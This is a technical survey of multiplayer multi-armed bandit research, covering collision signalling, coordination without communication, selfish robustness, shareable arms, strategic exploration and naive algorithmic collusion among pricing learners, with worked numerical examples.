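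*An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) makes the reports much shorter. It uses the known fact that a controller picking M channels in every round loses nothing in the long run if it always plays the M − 1 channels that look best and explores with just one. Among separate players, therefore, only one has to explore. This leader runs KL-UCB, while the followers play the channels that currently look best and don't have to measure anything. The leader contacts them only when the list of best channels changes, and sends channel numbers instead of statistics.

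Boursier and Perchet's survey gives the guarantee for DPE1, a version that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. The expected number of changes to the list stays below a bound that does not depend on T. As T grows, the ratio of team regret to log T approaches the constant in the controller's lower bound, so in the long run these players do as well as they would with a controller. SIC-MMAB is only guaranteed to come within a constant factor of that bound.

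Players can also use collisions to send the information missing from the swap requests. Device B can report that the second channel is worth only 0.1 to it, and the players can then calculate the best division directly. The survey describes BEACON, a 2021 algorithm of this kind in which players send only the change in each estimate since the last report. Its regret matches the guarantee for a standard centralised algorithm up to a factor logarithmic in the number of channels.

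A drawback of DPE1 is that the leader does all the exploring. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the unfairness of such arrangements by how far the worst-off player's reward falls below an equal share of the best possible total. By that measure, a device stuck on the 0.6 channel in the earlier example loses 0.15 in every round, even though team regret has stopped growing.

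SynCD divides the exploration and the good channels equally among players. Players report only when their estimates have become more precise by a set factor, and they leave out leading zeros, so 000110 becomes 110. The worst-off player's regret is of order (K/M) log T, compared with K log T for DPE1. The number of bits sent grows as log log T, which is 2.6 for a million rounds and 3.3 for a trillion. Communication in SIC-MMAB grows as the square of log log T, while in DPE1 it does not grow with T, so SynCD's advantage over DPE1 is fairness.

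### Is a collision a message?

Players who exchange binary numbers do seem to be communicating. Boursier and Perchet themselves describe SIC-MMAB as "hacking" the standard model, and blame the assumption that all players start at the same time.

Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, use a stricter definition of "no communication". They point out that a player can change what another player observes by colliding with it, and that all earlier algorithms for this problem used this. They also consider a variant of the game in which players who collide still lose their reward, but each sees a sample of the reward the channel would have given, so neither can affect what the other learns.

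On this stricter view, Musical Chairs also involves communication, since a player that collides learns that the channel may be taken. But the players use no code, and a player that has settled on a channel would keep choosing it whether or not others were still searching. In SIC-MMAB and DPE1, players give up reward to inform each other, using a code they share from the start. This is communication in the ordinary sense, even though it needs no extra equipment, so these algorithms do without communication only in the narrow sense described earlier.

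### Playing without any collisions

Bubeck and Budzinski asked what players can do without this kind of signalling. They consider two players, Alice and Bob, who share three arms. Suppose the two agree beforehand that after exploring, Alice will play the best arm and Bob the second best. If arms 1 and 2 are almost equally good, Alice may rank arm 1 first while Bob ranks it second, behind arm 2. Both then play arm 1 and collide for the rest of the game.

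The learners could agree to treat arms as tied when the difference between them is below some threshold. In a tie for first place, Alice would take the lower-numbered arm and Bob the higher-numbered one. But they may still collide when the difference is close to the threshold. If arm 2 is better than arm 1 by about that much, Alice may see a clear winner and play arm 2, while Bob sees a tie and also plays arm 2.

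Choosing the threshold at random makes such a disagreement unlikely. Both players must use the same random number, so the method needs shared randomness. If they draw the threshold between 0 and 0.06, and their estimates of the difference are 0.006 apart, they disagree at most one time in ten. With this method, regret grows roughly as T^(4/5).

To do better, Bubeck and Budzinski turn the problem into map colouring. A player's three estimates are the coordinates of a point in a cube. The players divide the cube into regions beforehand, and the colour of each region specifies one arm for Alice and another for Bob. Each player plays its assigned arm for the region containing its point. The two points are close together, since both players measure the same arms, but they may lie on opposite sides of a border. To prevent collisions, Alice's arm in each region must differ from Bob's arm in every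 neighbouring region.

With only three regions, one for each possible pair of best arms, every colouring breaks this rule somewhere. Splitting one region and adding two narrow strips along the cut solves the problem. The colours are as follows, in order around the map, with the last region bordering the first.

| Region | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms 1 and 3 are best** | 3 | 1 |
| **Arms 1 and 2 are best, first part** | 2 | 1 |
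| **First strip** | 3 | 1 |
| **Second strip** | 3 | 2 |
| **Arms 1 and 2 are best, second part** | 1 | 2 |
| **Arms 2 and 3 are best** | 3 | 2 |

At each of these borders only one player changes arm, and it never moves to or from the other player's arm. In the strips, however, Alice loses reward by playing arm 3 when arms 1 and 2 are better. To limit this loss, the players place the cut at random, so that no particular set of arms is likely to fall in a strip. They also make the strips narrower as their estimates improve.

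Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended this to any number of players and arms. They replaced the map with a decision tree that gradually separates good arms from bad ones. A player whose estimates are too close to a decision boundary stops at that point in the tree. Players with similar estimates therefore end up at the same point or at neighbouring points, and the colouring ensures that neighbours never choose the same arm. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the players never collide, and their regret is at most of order

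M · K^(11/2) · √(T log T).

This bound holds however close the means are, whereas the logarithmic bounds above become very large when the means are nearly equal. Its √T growth is close to the best possible for a guarantee of this kind.

The dependence on K is far worse, since doubling the number of arms multiplies the bound by about 45. With ten arms, and ignoring the unstated constant, the bound exceeds the total available reward for about the first 3 trillion rounds, which would take more than 90 years at a thousand rounds a second. The strategy may do better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

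Even a few collisions can help players coordinate. For two players and three arms, Bubeck and Budzinski also give a strategy that uses no randomness and still achieves regret of order √(T log T), but its players sometimes collide to coordinate.

### Players who come and go

Both the codes and the coloured map assume that all players start at the same time. Fan and colleagues' algorithm does not, but its players have to work out from collisions alone which channels are in use.

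Each player keeps a list of the channels that seem occupied. It usually plays a channel twice in a row, and it adds the channel to the list if it collided both times in at least 85 per cent of its recent pairs there. Once one unlisted channel is clearly better than the others and the player has used it twice in a row without a collision, the player settles there. A settled player uses its own channel at least once in any two consecutive rounds, so two rounds without a collision mean that no other player has settled on that channel.

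A player also tests the listed channels occasionally, and removes a channel from the list when at least 14.2 per cent of a long series of recent tests were free of collisions. The proof requires long series to make mistakes unlikely. With ten channels, at most two active players and a million rounds, a player needs 1,119 clear tests to conclude that a channel is free after the other player leaves. That takes about 22,000 rounds at the testing rate in the theorem.

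Zhou and colleagues treat an easier case, in which each player is active at regular intervals. They show that logarithmic regret is possible there.

### When an adversary chooses the rewards

All the methods so far assume that each channel's average quality stays the same. If it can change arbitrarily, players can no longer rely on past measurements, and signalling becomes harder. For example, when players cannot detect collisions, an adversary that fixes every reward in advance can set a channel's reward to 0 for as long as it likes. A player waiting for a signal on that channel cannot tell those zeros from collisions.

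Regret here is relative to the best fixed set of M channels in hindsight. In 2020 Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke found a strategy for two players whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Their bound for larger groups was weaker, at about T^(5/6) for three players. They conjectured that without shared randomness, even two players could not do better than T^(2/3).

Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, disproved the conjecture. Gan's strategy has regret of order

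M^(3/2) · √(KT) · log²(KMT)

for any number of players smaller than the number of channels, and a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean is public. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, though the other factors in the bounds also matter.

The conjecture had seemed plausible because a single learner that is penalized each time it switches arms has regret that must grow as T^(2/3), since it cannot learn without switching often. Players who share channels appear to face a similar penalty, because they have to tell each other about every change of plan. Gan avoids this by having one player, the coordinator, do the exploring. The coordinator can change channel in every round without telling anyone, while the followers change only about √(MT/K) times. For three players, ten channels and a million rounds, that is a few hundred changes,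 up to a constant factor.

The coordinator still has to tell the followers their new channels, and the followers have to report back. Since a reward of 0 is ambiguous, Gan's code relies on positive rewards, which prove that no one else was on the channel. In each signalling round, a common schedule specifies a random statement about the message. The sender joins the receiver's channel if the statement is false and stays away if it is true. A positive reward therefore means that the statement is true. If the receiver gets 0, it learns nothing and waits for the next statement.

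Suppose the message is 101, and the receiver gets positive rewards for the statements "the second digit is 0", "the first two digits add up to an odd number" and "the first and third digits add up to an even number". The receiver learns from the first two statements that the message starts with 10, and from the third that the last digit is 1.

The adversary can delay this message by setting rewards to 0, but then the best fixed set of channels also earns less. When every channel pays 0 in a round, the players make no progress but also have no regret. The receiver is more likely to learn something when more channels have positive rewards. Gan therefore measures delays by the number of channels with positive rewards instead of the number of rounds, and shows that the expected regret from sending a message is limited however the adversary arranges the zeros.

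The players also need a common random schedule that the adversary could not predict. They share a fixed table of possible schedules, which the adversary may know. After the adversary has set the rewards, the coordinator privately picks a row of the table at random and conveys the row's number to the followers through their rewards. It cannot observe whether they have learned the number, so it counts its own positive rewards and starts the main part of the strategy once the count is high enough that they almost certainly have.

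The result is mainly of theoretical interest. The table has roughly T^(9/2) entries, or about 10²⁷ for a million rounds, and Gan leaves open whether a small table would suffice. The players also need distinct labels, a common clock, and knowledge of K, M and T. Their regret is larger than a central controller's by a factor of M, ignoring logarithms, and nobody knows whether this is avoidable. The result also requires the adversary to fix the rewards in advance. An adversary that can react to the players' actions can force two players on three channels into regret proportional to T if they have no shared randomness, even if they can detect collisions.

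## Does the division last if each learner looks after itself?

In the channel game, a player has no reason to leave a good division once it exists. But a player may gain by interfering earlier, while the players are still working out who takes which channel. The algorithms described so far assume that no player does this.

*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) shows how a selfish player could exploit algorithms such as Musical Chairs. Suppose two devices share channels with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Under Musical Chairs, each device has an even chance of getting the best channel, so its expected reward is 0.75 a round. A selfish device can explore as usual, then go straight to the 0.9 channel and stay there. The other device collides whenever it tries that channel, so it settles on the 0.6 channel. Over a million rounds, the selfish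 device earns about 150,000 more in reward than it would expect from following Musical Chairs.

Some algorithms let a player settle as soon as it is confident that a channel is good and free. A selfish player can then stop exploring early. It might settle on the wrong channel, but that risk is small compared with the benefit of choosing first.

A selfish device can exploit algorithms that send data through collisions, such as SIC-MMAB, by lying. Suppose it reports that it always failed on the best channel and always succeeded on the worst, while the other device honestly reports success rates of 0.9 and 0.3. Both report 0.6 for the middle channel. If each report covers the same number of trials, the pooled averages are 0.45, 0.6 and 0.65, from the best channel to the worst. The honest device then drops the best channel and leaves it to the liar. In a larger group, a device can also alter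 another's message by colliding with the receiver, which turns a 0 into a 1. The receiver cannot tell which device caused the collision.

### Jammers and selfish players

Earlier research on hostile players dealt mostly with jammers, which try to reduce the others' rewards regardless of their own. In *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions*, Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of collisions the attackers cause, and prove that some such growth is unavoidable.

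A defence against jammers does not work against selfish players. If someone is jamming the best channel, the sensible response is to leave it. But a selfish player can then pose as a jammer and have the best channel to itself. To deter this, the others have to keep using the channel so that the selfish player also loses reward.

In the example, if the honest device leaves, it earns 0.6 a round and the squatter earns 0.9. If it spends half its time on the disputed channel, it earns only 0.3, but the squatter's reward falls to 0.45. A selfish squatter would then do better to cooperate and earn 0.75, but a jammer would carry on, and the honest device would lose half its reward without stopping the jammer.

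### Removing the prize

Boursier and Perchet look for algorithms that a selfish player has almost no reason to abandon. They use the idea of an ε-Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies is one if, for every player j and every other strategy that j might use while the rest keep to theirs,

(j's expected total reward after switching) ≤ (j's expected total reward without switching) + ε.

With ε = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the whole T-round game. For a learning algorithm, the aim is an ε that grows more slowly than T, so that the average gain per round from cheating approaches zero as T grows. Musical Chairs fails this test because the squatter gains 0.15 in every round.

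Their algorithm for statistic sensing, Selfish-Robust MMAB, works as follows.

1. The players choose channels at random and estimate M, the number of players, from how often they collide. They measure the collision rate on each channel separately before averaging, which makes the estimate harder to manipulate.
2. They use Musical Chairs to give each player a different rank.
3. They rotate through the M channels that look best, each one step behind another. When a player reaches the last channel on its list, it tosses a coin to decide whether to play it or to test a channel outside the list that might be better.

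Rotation makes all ranks equally valuable, so nobody gains by rigging them. A player also gains nothing by staying on one channel, because in every round the other players occupy all of the M best channels except the one the schedule assigns to it. A device that stays on the 0.9 channel collides with the other device every second round and earns an average of 0.45 a round instead of 0.75. It also can't drive the other device away by making the channel look bad, because with statistic sensing a player sees the reward it would have received alone, even when it collides.

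A selfish player can still let the others test the bad channels, or interfere while they count and rank themselves. Boursier and Perchet prove that the player gains at most the sum of two terms. The first is the lower bound given earlier for a controller's team regret, and the second is of order (μ₁/μ_K) · K³ log T, where μ₁ and μ_K are the means of the best and worst channels. In the earlier example with two players and channels of mean 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the first term is 18.6 over a million rounds, in which an honest player earns about 850,000. The second is about 670 times an unstated constant. The proof allows the selfish player to know all the means in advance, so a player who has to learn them would probably gain less.

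Team regret is also logarithmic. Apart from the regret added by counting and ranking, it equals the best possible for players that ignore collisions. A player that hurts others also loses reward itself. In this example, to reduce another player's reward by 1,000, it must give up about 890 of its own, less a logarithmic term.

### Punishing everyone

Players with full sensing can go back to pooling their measurements, provided they can detect lies and punish them. Boursier and Perchet's SIC-GT, a version of SIC-MMAB for three or more players, does this. To detect tampering, the receiver of a message sends it back to the sender. If a third player has turned 010 into 110 by adding a collision, the receiver sends back 110. The third player cannot change this back to 010, because players can add collisions but not remove them. The sender sees that the returned message differs from the original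 and knows that someone interfered.

A player may also lie about its own results. Each player therefore reports to two leaders, who check that they received the same figures. For each channel, the leaders discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest, so a single liar has little influence.

When a player detects tampering, all the players begin a punishment that lasts for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The punishment has to apply to everyone because nobody knows who tampered.

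If players punished a defector by choosing channels at random, the defector could still earn more than it would by cooperating. Suppose three players share ten channels, of which the best three have means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A cooperating player earns 0.6 a round on average. If the other two choose at random, a player that stays on the best channel is alone there 81 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.729 a round.

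SIC-GT instead has the punishers crowd the better channels. Each punisher plays the 0.9 channel at least 26.5 per cent of the time and the 0.6 channel at least 10 per cent. The culprit then earns at most 0.486 on either of these channels and no more than 0.3 on any other, which is at least 19 per cent less than it would earn by cooperating.

With this threat, both team regret and the gain from cheating are logarithmic, and the regret is close to what a central controller could achieve. It resembles the threat of a price war, which can keep prices high between two sellers, except that here the designers write the threat into the software. The threat may not be credible, because the learners who punish a cheater also lose reward, but a Nash equilibrium does not require credible threats. Boursier and Perchet leave stricter kinds of equilibrium to future work.

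### Why it fails without sensing

Neither method works for cheap sensors that see only their own rewards. Boursier and Perchet prove that in this setting no algorithm can make both team regret and the gain from cheating grow more slowly than T.

The proof compares two cases. In the squatter case, one of the M players plays the best channel in every round, and the others follow the program. In the dead-channel case, there are only M − 1 players, all following the program, and that channel always gives 0. The other channels are the same in both cases.

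A player that follows the program receives 0 whenever it tries the disputed channel, whether it collides with the squatter or the channel is dead. Its rewards elsewhere follow the same pattern in both cases. It observes nothing but its rewards, so it must behave the same way in both cases.

If the program has low regret on every problem, the number of visits to the dead channel must grow more slowly than T, because each visit wastes a reward that the player could have earned elsewhere. The players make equally few visits in the squatter case, so the squatter is alone in nearly every round and its total reward is μ₁T minus an amount that grows more slowly than T.

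If everyone follows the program, the M players together earn at most μ₁ + … + μ_M a round. At least one of them therefore earns no more than the average of these means, which is less than μ₁ if the best channel is strictly better than the second best. That player could gain an amount proportional to T by squatting, so the program does not deter cheating.

The example with means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 shows why the other device cannot simply retaliate. To reduce the squatter's average reward to 0.75, it would have to visit the first channel in one round out of six. If the channel were really dead, each visit would lose 0.6 in reward, and regret would grow by an average of 0.1 a round forever.

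The argument assumes the players do not know M, because otherwise they could tell the two cases apart. It also lets the squatter pick the best channel without searching for it, because a Nash equilibrium must withstand every strategy, including one that picks the best channel by luck. A similar result holds for a player that commits to a random channel, if the best channel is K times as good as the next. It is an open question whether some algorithm could withstand selfish strategies if they were limited to "reasonable" ones.

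Players can cooperate despite the ambiguity of a 0. Gan's players do so even when an adversary sets the rewards, though they know M and follow the program.

### When the channels suit some players better

Selfish players can also lie about what they want. In the earlier example, where two channels are worth 0.9 and 0.8 to device A but 0.9 and 0.1 to device B, the joint optimum gives A the second channel, for a total of 1.7. Suppose A behaves as if the second channel were worth nothing to it. An algorithm that finds the joint optimum then gives A the first channel, because that assignment appears to total 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the alternative appears to total 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. A gains 0.1 a round, B loses 0.8, and the true total falls to 1.0.

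Boursier and Perchet generalise this in a second impossibility proof, which shows that even with full sensing, no algorithm can always come close to the joint optimum and also deter players from acting as if they had different preferences. They connect this to Zhou's 1990 theorem that, for three or more players, no random way of assigning items can treat players with equal values equally, make honesty always each player's best strategy, and leave no way to help one player without hurting another.

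They therefore replace the joint optimum with an easier target, random serial dictatorship. The players line up in random order, and each takes the channel it likes best among those left. A player cannot gain by lying about its preferences, because its place in line is random and it already gets its favorite remaining channel when its turn comes. In the example, the total is 1.0 if A chooses first and 1.7 if B does, or 1.35 on average.

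The loss in welfare can be large. *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* (Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang, 2014) covers n players and n items, with each player's values on a normalised scale. If the best possible total is U, random serial dictatorship achieves at least U²/(en) on average, where e is about 2.72, and no truthful method can guarantee more than U²/n. For ten players and a best total of 8, these bounds are 2.4 and 6.4.

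If the players' values are not on a common scale, there is no useful guarantee on total value. *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (2011) explains that nearly all the value may come from giving one item to one particular player, and another player will probably choose that item first.

Boursier and Perchet's algorithm for this target, RSD-GT, rotates the order in which players choose, so they gain nothing by competing for a place in it. It also uses a grim trigger, under which players permanently punish any deviation they detect. The punishment works only if the players' values are similar. With ten channels and three players, each player's value for a channel must be within about 5 per cent of a figure common to all players, which rules out devices as different as A and B. Nobody knows whether a robust algorithm exists for values that differ more widely.

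The problem is easier if the arms themselves can settle disputes, as when employers choose among applicants. Wang and Li (2025), in *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, assume that all arms rank the players in the same order, which fixes the order of choice. The players still have to learn their own preferences. For N players and K arms, with a smallest gap of Δ between mean rewards, regret is of order

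N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ,

which matches the known lower bound. The previous best result was K log T/Δ². With two players, 100 arms and a gap of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is a fall from 10,000 log T to 1,200 log T.

### When players can share an arm

In the models described so far, players stay apart because a collision destroys the whole reward. *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder case, in which players on the same arm split its reward equally on average. It gives the example of video creators who choose the same topic and split its audience.

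Suppose two players have arms worth 0.9 and 0.4. If both choose the first arm, each gets 0.45, and neither would do better by moving to the second. Together they get 0.9, although they would get 1.3 on separate arms. Splitting up would not last, because the player on the second arm could gain 0.05 by moving to the first, which would reduce the other's reward by 0.45. Taking turns on the first arm would give each player 0.65 on average, but the player whose turn it was to take the second arm would get more in that round by staying on the first.

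The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in equilibrium, here 1.3/0.9, or about 1.44. Xu and colleagues prove that with M players and K arms it is at most

(M + min(K, M) − 1)/M.

This is 1.5 for two players and always less than 2. In equilibrium, the number of players on an arm is roughly proportional to the arm's value.

The SMAA algorithm resembles Selfish-Robust MMAB, but its players rotate through the places in this equilibrium instead of the M best arms. Each player must see the full reward of the arm it pulls as well as its own share. The number of rounds spent away from equilibrium and the gain from cheating both grow only logarithmically. In a simulation with eight players and 25 arms, the players were out of equilibrium in 14 per cent of the first 500,000 rounds. In this game, players who each learn successfully can therefore reliably end up with a total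 reward below the joint optimum.

The loss can be larger if players start with mistaken beliefs. In Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, a contested arm pays one of its players, chosen at random. Their price of anarchy is

1 + (μ₂ + … + μ_M)/μ₁.

In the worst case, players care only about the current round and all believe that arm 1 is more than M times as good as any other, so they all keep choosing it and never learn otherwise. With ten players and ten nearly equal arms, they earn about a tenth of the optimum. The ratio of the optimum to their earnings grows without limit as the number of players increases.

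Li and Duan prove that controlling only the information such players receive cannot keep the ratio finite. They propose a planner that recommends arms, charges some players and pays others. In the two-player example above, the player on the 0.9 arm could pay the other 0.25, leaving both with 0.65. The planner is a central authority, and the players must report their observations to it.

### Who does the exploring?

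Players may also disagree about who should bear the cost of trying uncertain options. Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, isolate this problem by removing collisions altogether. Two players, Alice and Bob, choose between a predictable arm with a known success probability p and a risky arm whose success probability is unknown. Each sees which arm the other chooses, but not the result. Each tries to maximise

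(own reward) + λ · (the other's reward),

where λ is −1 for competitors, 0 for neutral players and 1 for cooperators. A reward in the next round is worth d times as much as one now, with d less than 1.

A lone player would try the risky arm only if p were below a value g, called the Gittins index. The index is higher than the risky arm's expected success probability, m, because trying the arm also provides information. The table gives the thresholds that Brânzei and Peres prove for two players, where w is the variance of the players' initial beliefs about the risky arm. The numbers are for d = 0.9 and a risky arm that is equally likely to have any success probability from 0 to 1, so m = 0.5 and w = 1/12.

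| Players | Explore if p is below | Do not explore if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Competing** | m + dw/2 = 0.538 | (dm + g)/(1 + d) = 0.607 |
| **Alone** | g = 0.703 | g = 0.703 |
| **Cooperating** | g + d²w(1 − d)/4 = 0.705 | ((1 − d)m + 2d)/(1 + d) = 0.974 |

Competitors explore less because a rival can copy them. If Alice tries the risky arm first, Bob can stay on the predictable arm for that round and the next, and then repeat each of her choices one round later. He benefits from her discoveries without taking the risk of the first trial. When p is 0.65, Alice would explore if she were alone, but she would fall behind if she explored against this strategy.

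Competitors still explore a little, because Bob sees Alice's choices but not her results, so what she learns gives her a brief advantage. If he saw the results too, she would play whichever arm currently looked better. Cooperators explore more because a discovery helps both, although the proven increase over what a lone player would explore is tiny in this example.

Brânzei and Peres also prove that competing and neutral players always end up on the same arm. That outcome would be very bad for the players in the channel game, so the thresholds do not carry over directly. In their survey, Boursier and Perchet expect a similar effect in the channel game, where selfish players would commit sooner to good channels to keep them.

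But selfishness does not always reduce exploration. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two neutral players who take turns choosing between a safe arm and a costly risky one. A single success proves that the risky arm is good. When results are public, each player leaves too much of the experimenting to the other.

When players can see each other's choices but not the results, a player can keep trying the risky arm after a failure to suggest that the attempt succeeded, which encourages the other to continue. In equilibria without randomised choices, the players together make between one and two times as many failed attempts before giving up as would be best for them jointly.

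Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, find that self-interested learners can explore too much or too little. In their model, two epsilon-greedy learners start at a small reward and may leave to find a larger one far away, splitting any reward they reach together. Each learner chooses an exploration rate, which then stays fixed. When the learners choose their rates in response to each other, often both explore or both stay, even where they would earn more in total if only one explored. A signal that one has found the distant reward can remove many of the cases in which both explore.

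With full communication, players can punish a free rider without hurting everyone else. In *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026), players exchange verifiable records of their choices and rewards. In each round, players first reveal which arm they chose, and only those who followed the plan receive the others' results. Anyone who shirks permanently loses access to the shared data. If the results were shared first, a player could use them and then leave.

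This threat makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium, and each of m players running UCB has about 1/m of the regret it would have alone. The threat depends on the players knowing who cheated, and players on a radio channel cannot learn that from a collision.

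## How do learners that ignore each other settle on the high price?

Two sellers benefit from always choosing the same price as each other, because neither finds out how profitable undercutting would be. Two radios that always chose the same channel would collide every time.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied competing sellers that each run a bandit rule as if they had the market to themselves, and found that a version of UCB can lead them to prices above the Nash equilibrium. Douglas and colleagues showed that the effect, which a 2024 version of their paper, *Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, calls "naive collusion", extends well beyond that rule. As before, the sellers earn β each if both price high and γ each if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 1 and its rival earns 0. Whether naive collusion happens depends largely on how much randomness the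 sellers' rules contain and whether that randomness ever stops.

### Two identical UCB sellers

In this example, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, and both sellers use the version of UCB with a constant in place of ln t. To keep the arithmetic simple, the bonus for a price is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the seller has charged it. Each seller always charges an untried price first, choosing the high price if both are untried.

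| Round | High price: average + bonus | Low price: average + bonus | Both choose | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Untried | Untried | High | 0.6 |
| **2** | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | Untried | Low | 0.3 |
| **3** | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | High | 0.6 |
| **4** | 0.6 + 0.71 = 1.31 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | High | 0.6 |
| **5** | 0.6 + 0.58 = 1.18 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | Low | 0.3 |
| **6** | 0.6 + 0.58 = 1.18 | 0.3 + 0.71 = 1.01 | High | 0.6 |

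The averages never change after round 2, because the high price always earns 0.6 and the low price always earns 0.3. The bonus occasionally sends the sellers back to the low price, always together. They try it for the eleventh time after about 3,800 rounds and for the twelfth after about 438,000. They never try it again, because the low price's average plus bonus is then 0.59, while the high price's total is always above 0.6.

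Neither seller ever sees the payoff of 1. If one of them had priced low alone in round 3, its average for the low price would have risen to 0.65, and the low price would have looked better than the high one.

Douglas and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any deterministic rule that tries both prices at least once. Because the rule is deterministic, two sellers that both use it and start with empty records choose the same price and earn the same profit in every round. Once they have tried both prices, their average profits are exactly β and γ, and β is larger.

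This proof is about which price the sellers rank first, so it also covers a rule that alternates between the high and low prices forever. Sellers using that rule would have "learned to collude" by the paper's definition, even though they would charge the low price half the time. Sellers using the UCB rule above nearly always charge the high price.

Breaking ties at random doesn't prevent this. Suppose that in round 1 one seller prices high and earns 0, while the other prices low and earns 1. In round 2 each tries the price it hasn't used yet. Both have now earned 0 from the high price and 1 from the low price, so with identical records they choose the same price from round 3 on.

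At first the low price looks much better, so both learners charge it in rounds 3 to 5. Each now earns only 0.3 a round, which pulls the low price's average down from 1 to 0.475. In round 6 the bonus makes both return to the high price, where each earns 0.6. After round 9 the high price averages 0.45 and the low price 0.44. The high price stays ahead from then on, because its average can only rise towards 0.6 and the low price's can only fall towards 0.3.

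This works only if the bonus is large enough to make the sellers try the high price again after that first 0. Douglas and colleagues define the bonus as √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where a smaller δ means more exploration, and prove that any δ below e^(−γ²/2) is small enough. With γ = 0.3 the limit is 0.956, so the result covers all sellers except those with almost no bonus.

### Synchronicity

Sellers may match prices often enough for the high price to look better, even if they don't match in every round. Douglas and colleagues measure this with *synchronicity*, which is how often the rival also chose a given price in the rounds when the seller chose it. Synchronicity is written s_H for the high price and s_L for the low price.

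When a seller prices high, it earns β if the rival matches and 0 otherwise, so its average at the high price is

β · s_H.

When it prices low, it earns γ if the rival matches and 1 otherwise, so its average at the low price is

γ · s_L + 1 · (1 − s_L) = 1 − (1 − γ) · s_L.

The first average is higher than the second when

β · s_H + (1 − γ) · s_L > 1.

Identical deterministic sellers have s_H = s_L = 1, and the condition becomes β > γ, which is always true in this game.

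Because β is less than 1, good results at the high price are not enough for a seller to meet the condition. It must also have had poor results at the low price, which it gets only when its rival prices low at the same time. Two 12-round histories from the paper, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, show how much this matters.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds with both high** | 10 | 5 |
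| **Rounds with only seller 1 high** | 1 | 1 |
| **Rounds with only seller 2 high** | 1 | 1 |
| **Rounds with both low** | 0 | 5 |
| **Synchronicity on high** | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| **Synchronicity on low** | 0 | 0.83 |
| **Average at the high price** | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| **Average at the low price** | 1 | 0.375 |
| **β · s_H + (1 − γ) · s_L** | 0.45 | 1.04 |

The first pair has cooperated far more and earned more, 6 each compared with 4.75. But each of its sellers has priced low only once, while the other was pricing high, and received a payoff of 1, so both now rank the low price first. The sellers in the second pair have gone five rounds without undercutting each other, and they rank the high price first.

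If the sellers' choices are uncorrelated, the high price can never look better. Suppose the rival prices high in a share p of the rounds, regardless of what the seller does. Then s_H = p and s_L = 1 − p, and the left side of the condition is

β · p + (1 − γ) · (1 − p).

This is a weighted average of β and 1 − γ. Both are below 1, so the average is too.

More generally, Douglas and colleagues prove that the sellers' choices must be positively correlated, meaning that the share of rounds in which both price high must exceed the product of their individual shares. In the second pair, each seller prices high half the time. If they chose independently, both would price high in a quarter of rounds on average, but they do so in 5/12. In the first pair, the share is 0.833 and the product is 0.840. This correlation is slightly negative, so the low price would look better to these sellers whatever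 β and γ were.

For sellers to settle on the high price, their choices must be positively correlated, but that may not be enough. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, sellers with equal synchronicity on both prices need to choose the same price in at least 77 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for two sellers tossing coins. Correlation also matters for sellers that estimate a demand curve instead of keeping an average for each price. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) finds that when such sellers leave rivals' prices out of their estimates, correlated price experiments can move the market away from the Nash equilibrium.

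### Sellers that never stop experimenting

With two prices and a fixed ε of 0.1, an epsilon-greedy seller charges the price it ranks first 95 per cent of the time and the other price 5 per cent of the time, whatever its rival does.

Suppose β = 0.6, γ = 0.3 and both sellers rank the high price first. While these rankings last, each seller's average at the high price tends towards 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and its average at the low price tends towards 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.965, because its rival usually prices high. Eventually one of them ranks the low price first.

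If both sellers rank the low price first, the averages tend towards 0.03 for the high price and 0.335 for the low one, so neither seller has a reason to change. If their rankings differ, both come to rank the low price first. Douglas and colleagues conclude that only the competitive ranking, with the low price first, can last, whatever ε is and even if the two sellers use different values. In their simulations of 10,000 rounds, the high price ranked first for some periods, but the sellers ended up ranking the low price first.

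A more general proof covers rules that always leave each price some minimum chance of being chosen. If both sellers' probabilities settle at fixed values, the low price must look better in the long run, because choices made with fixed, independent probabilities are uncorrelated.

The condition about settling down is essential. The paper shows this with a rule under which a seller prices high with probability 0.99 in even-numbered rounds and 0.51 in odd-numbered rounds. Two sellers using this rule draw their random numbers separately and ignore their profits. But nearly all their low prices fall in odd rounds, so when one seller prices low, its rival does too 48 per cent of the time, although the rival prices low in only a quarter of all rounds. Synchronicity is 0.827 on the high price and 0.480 on the low one.

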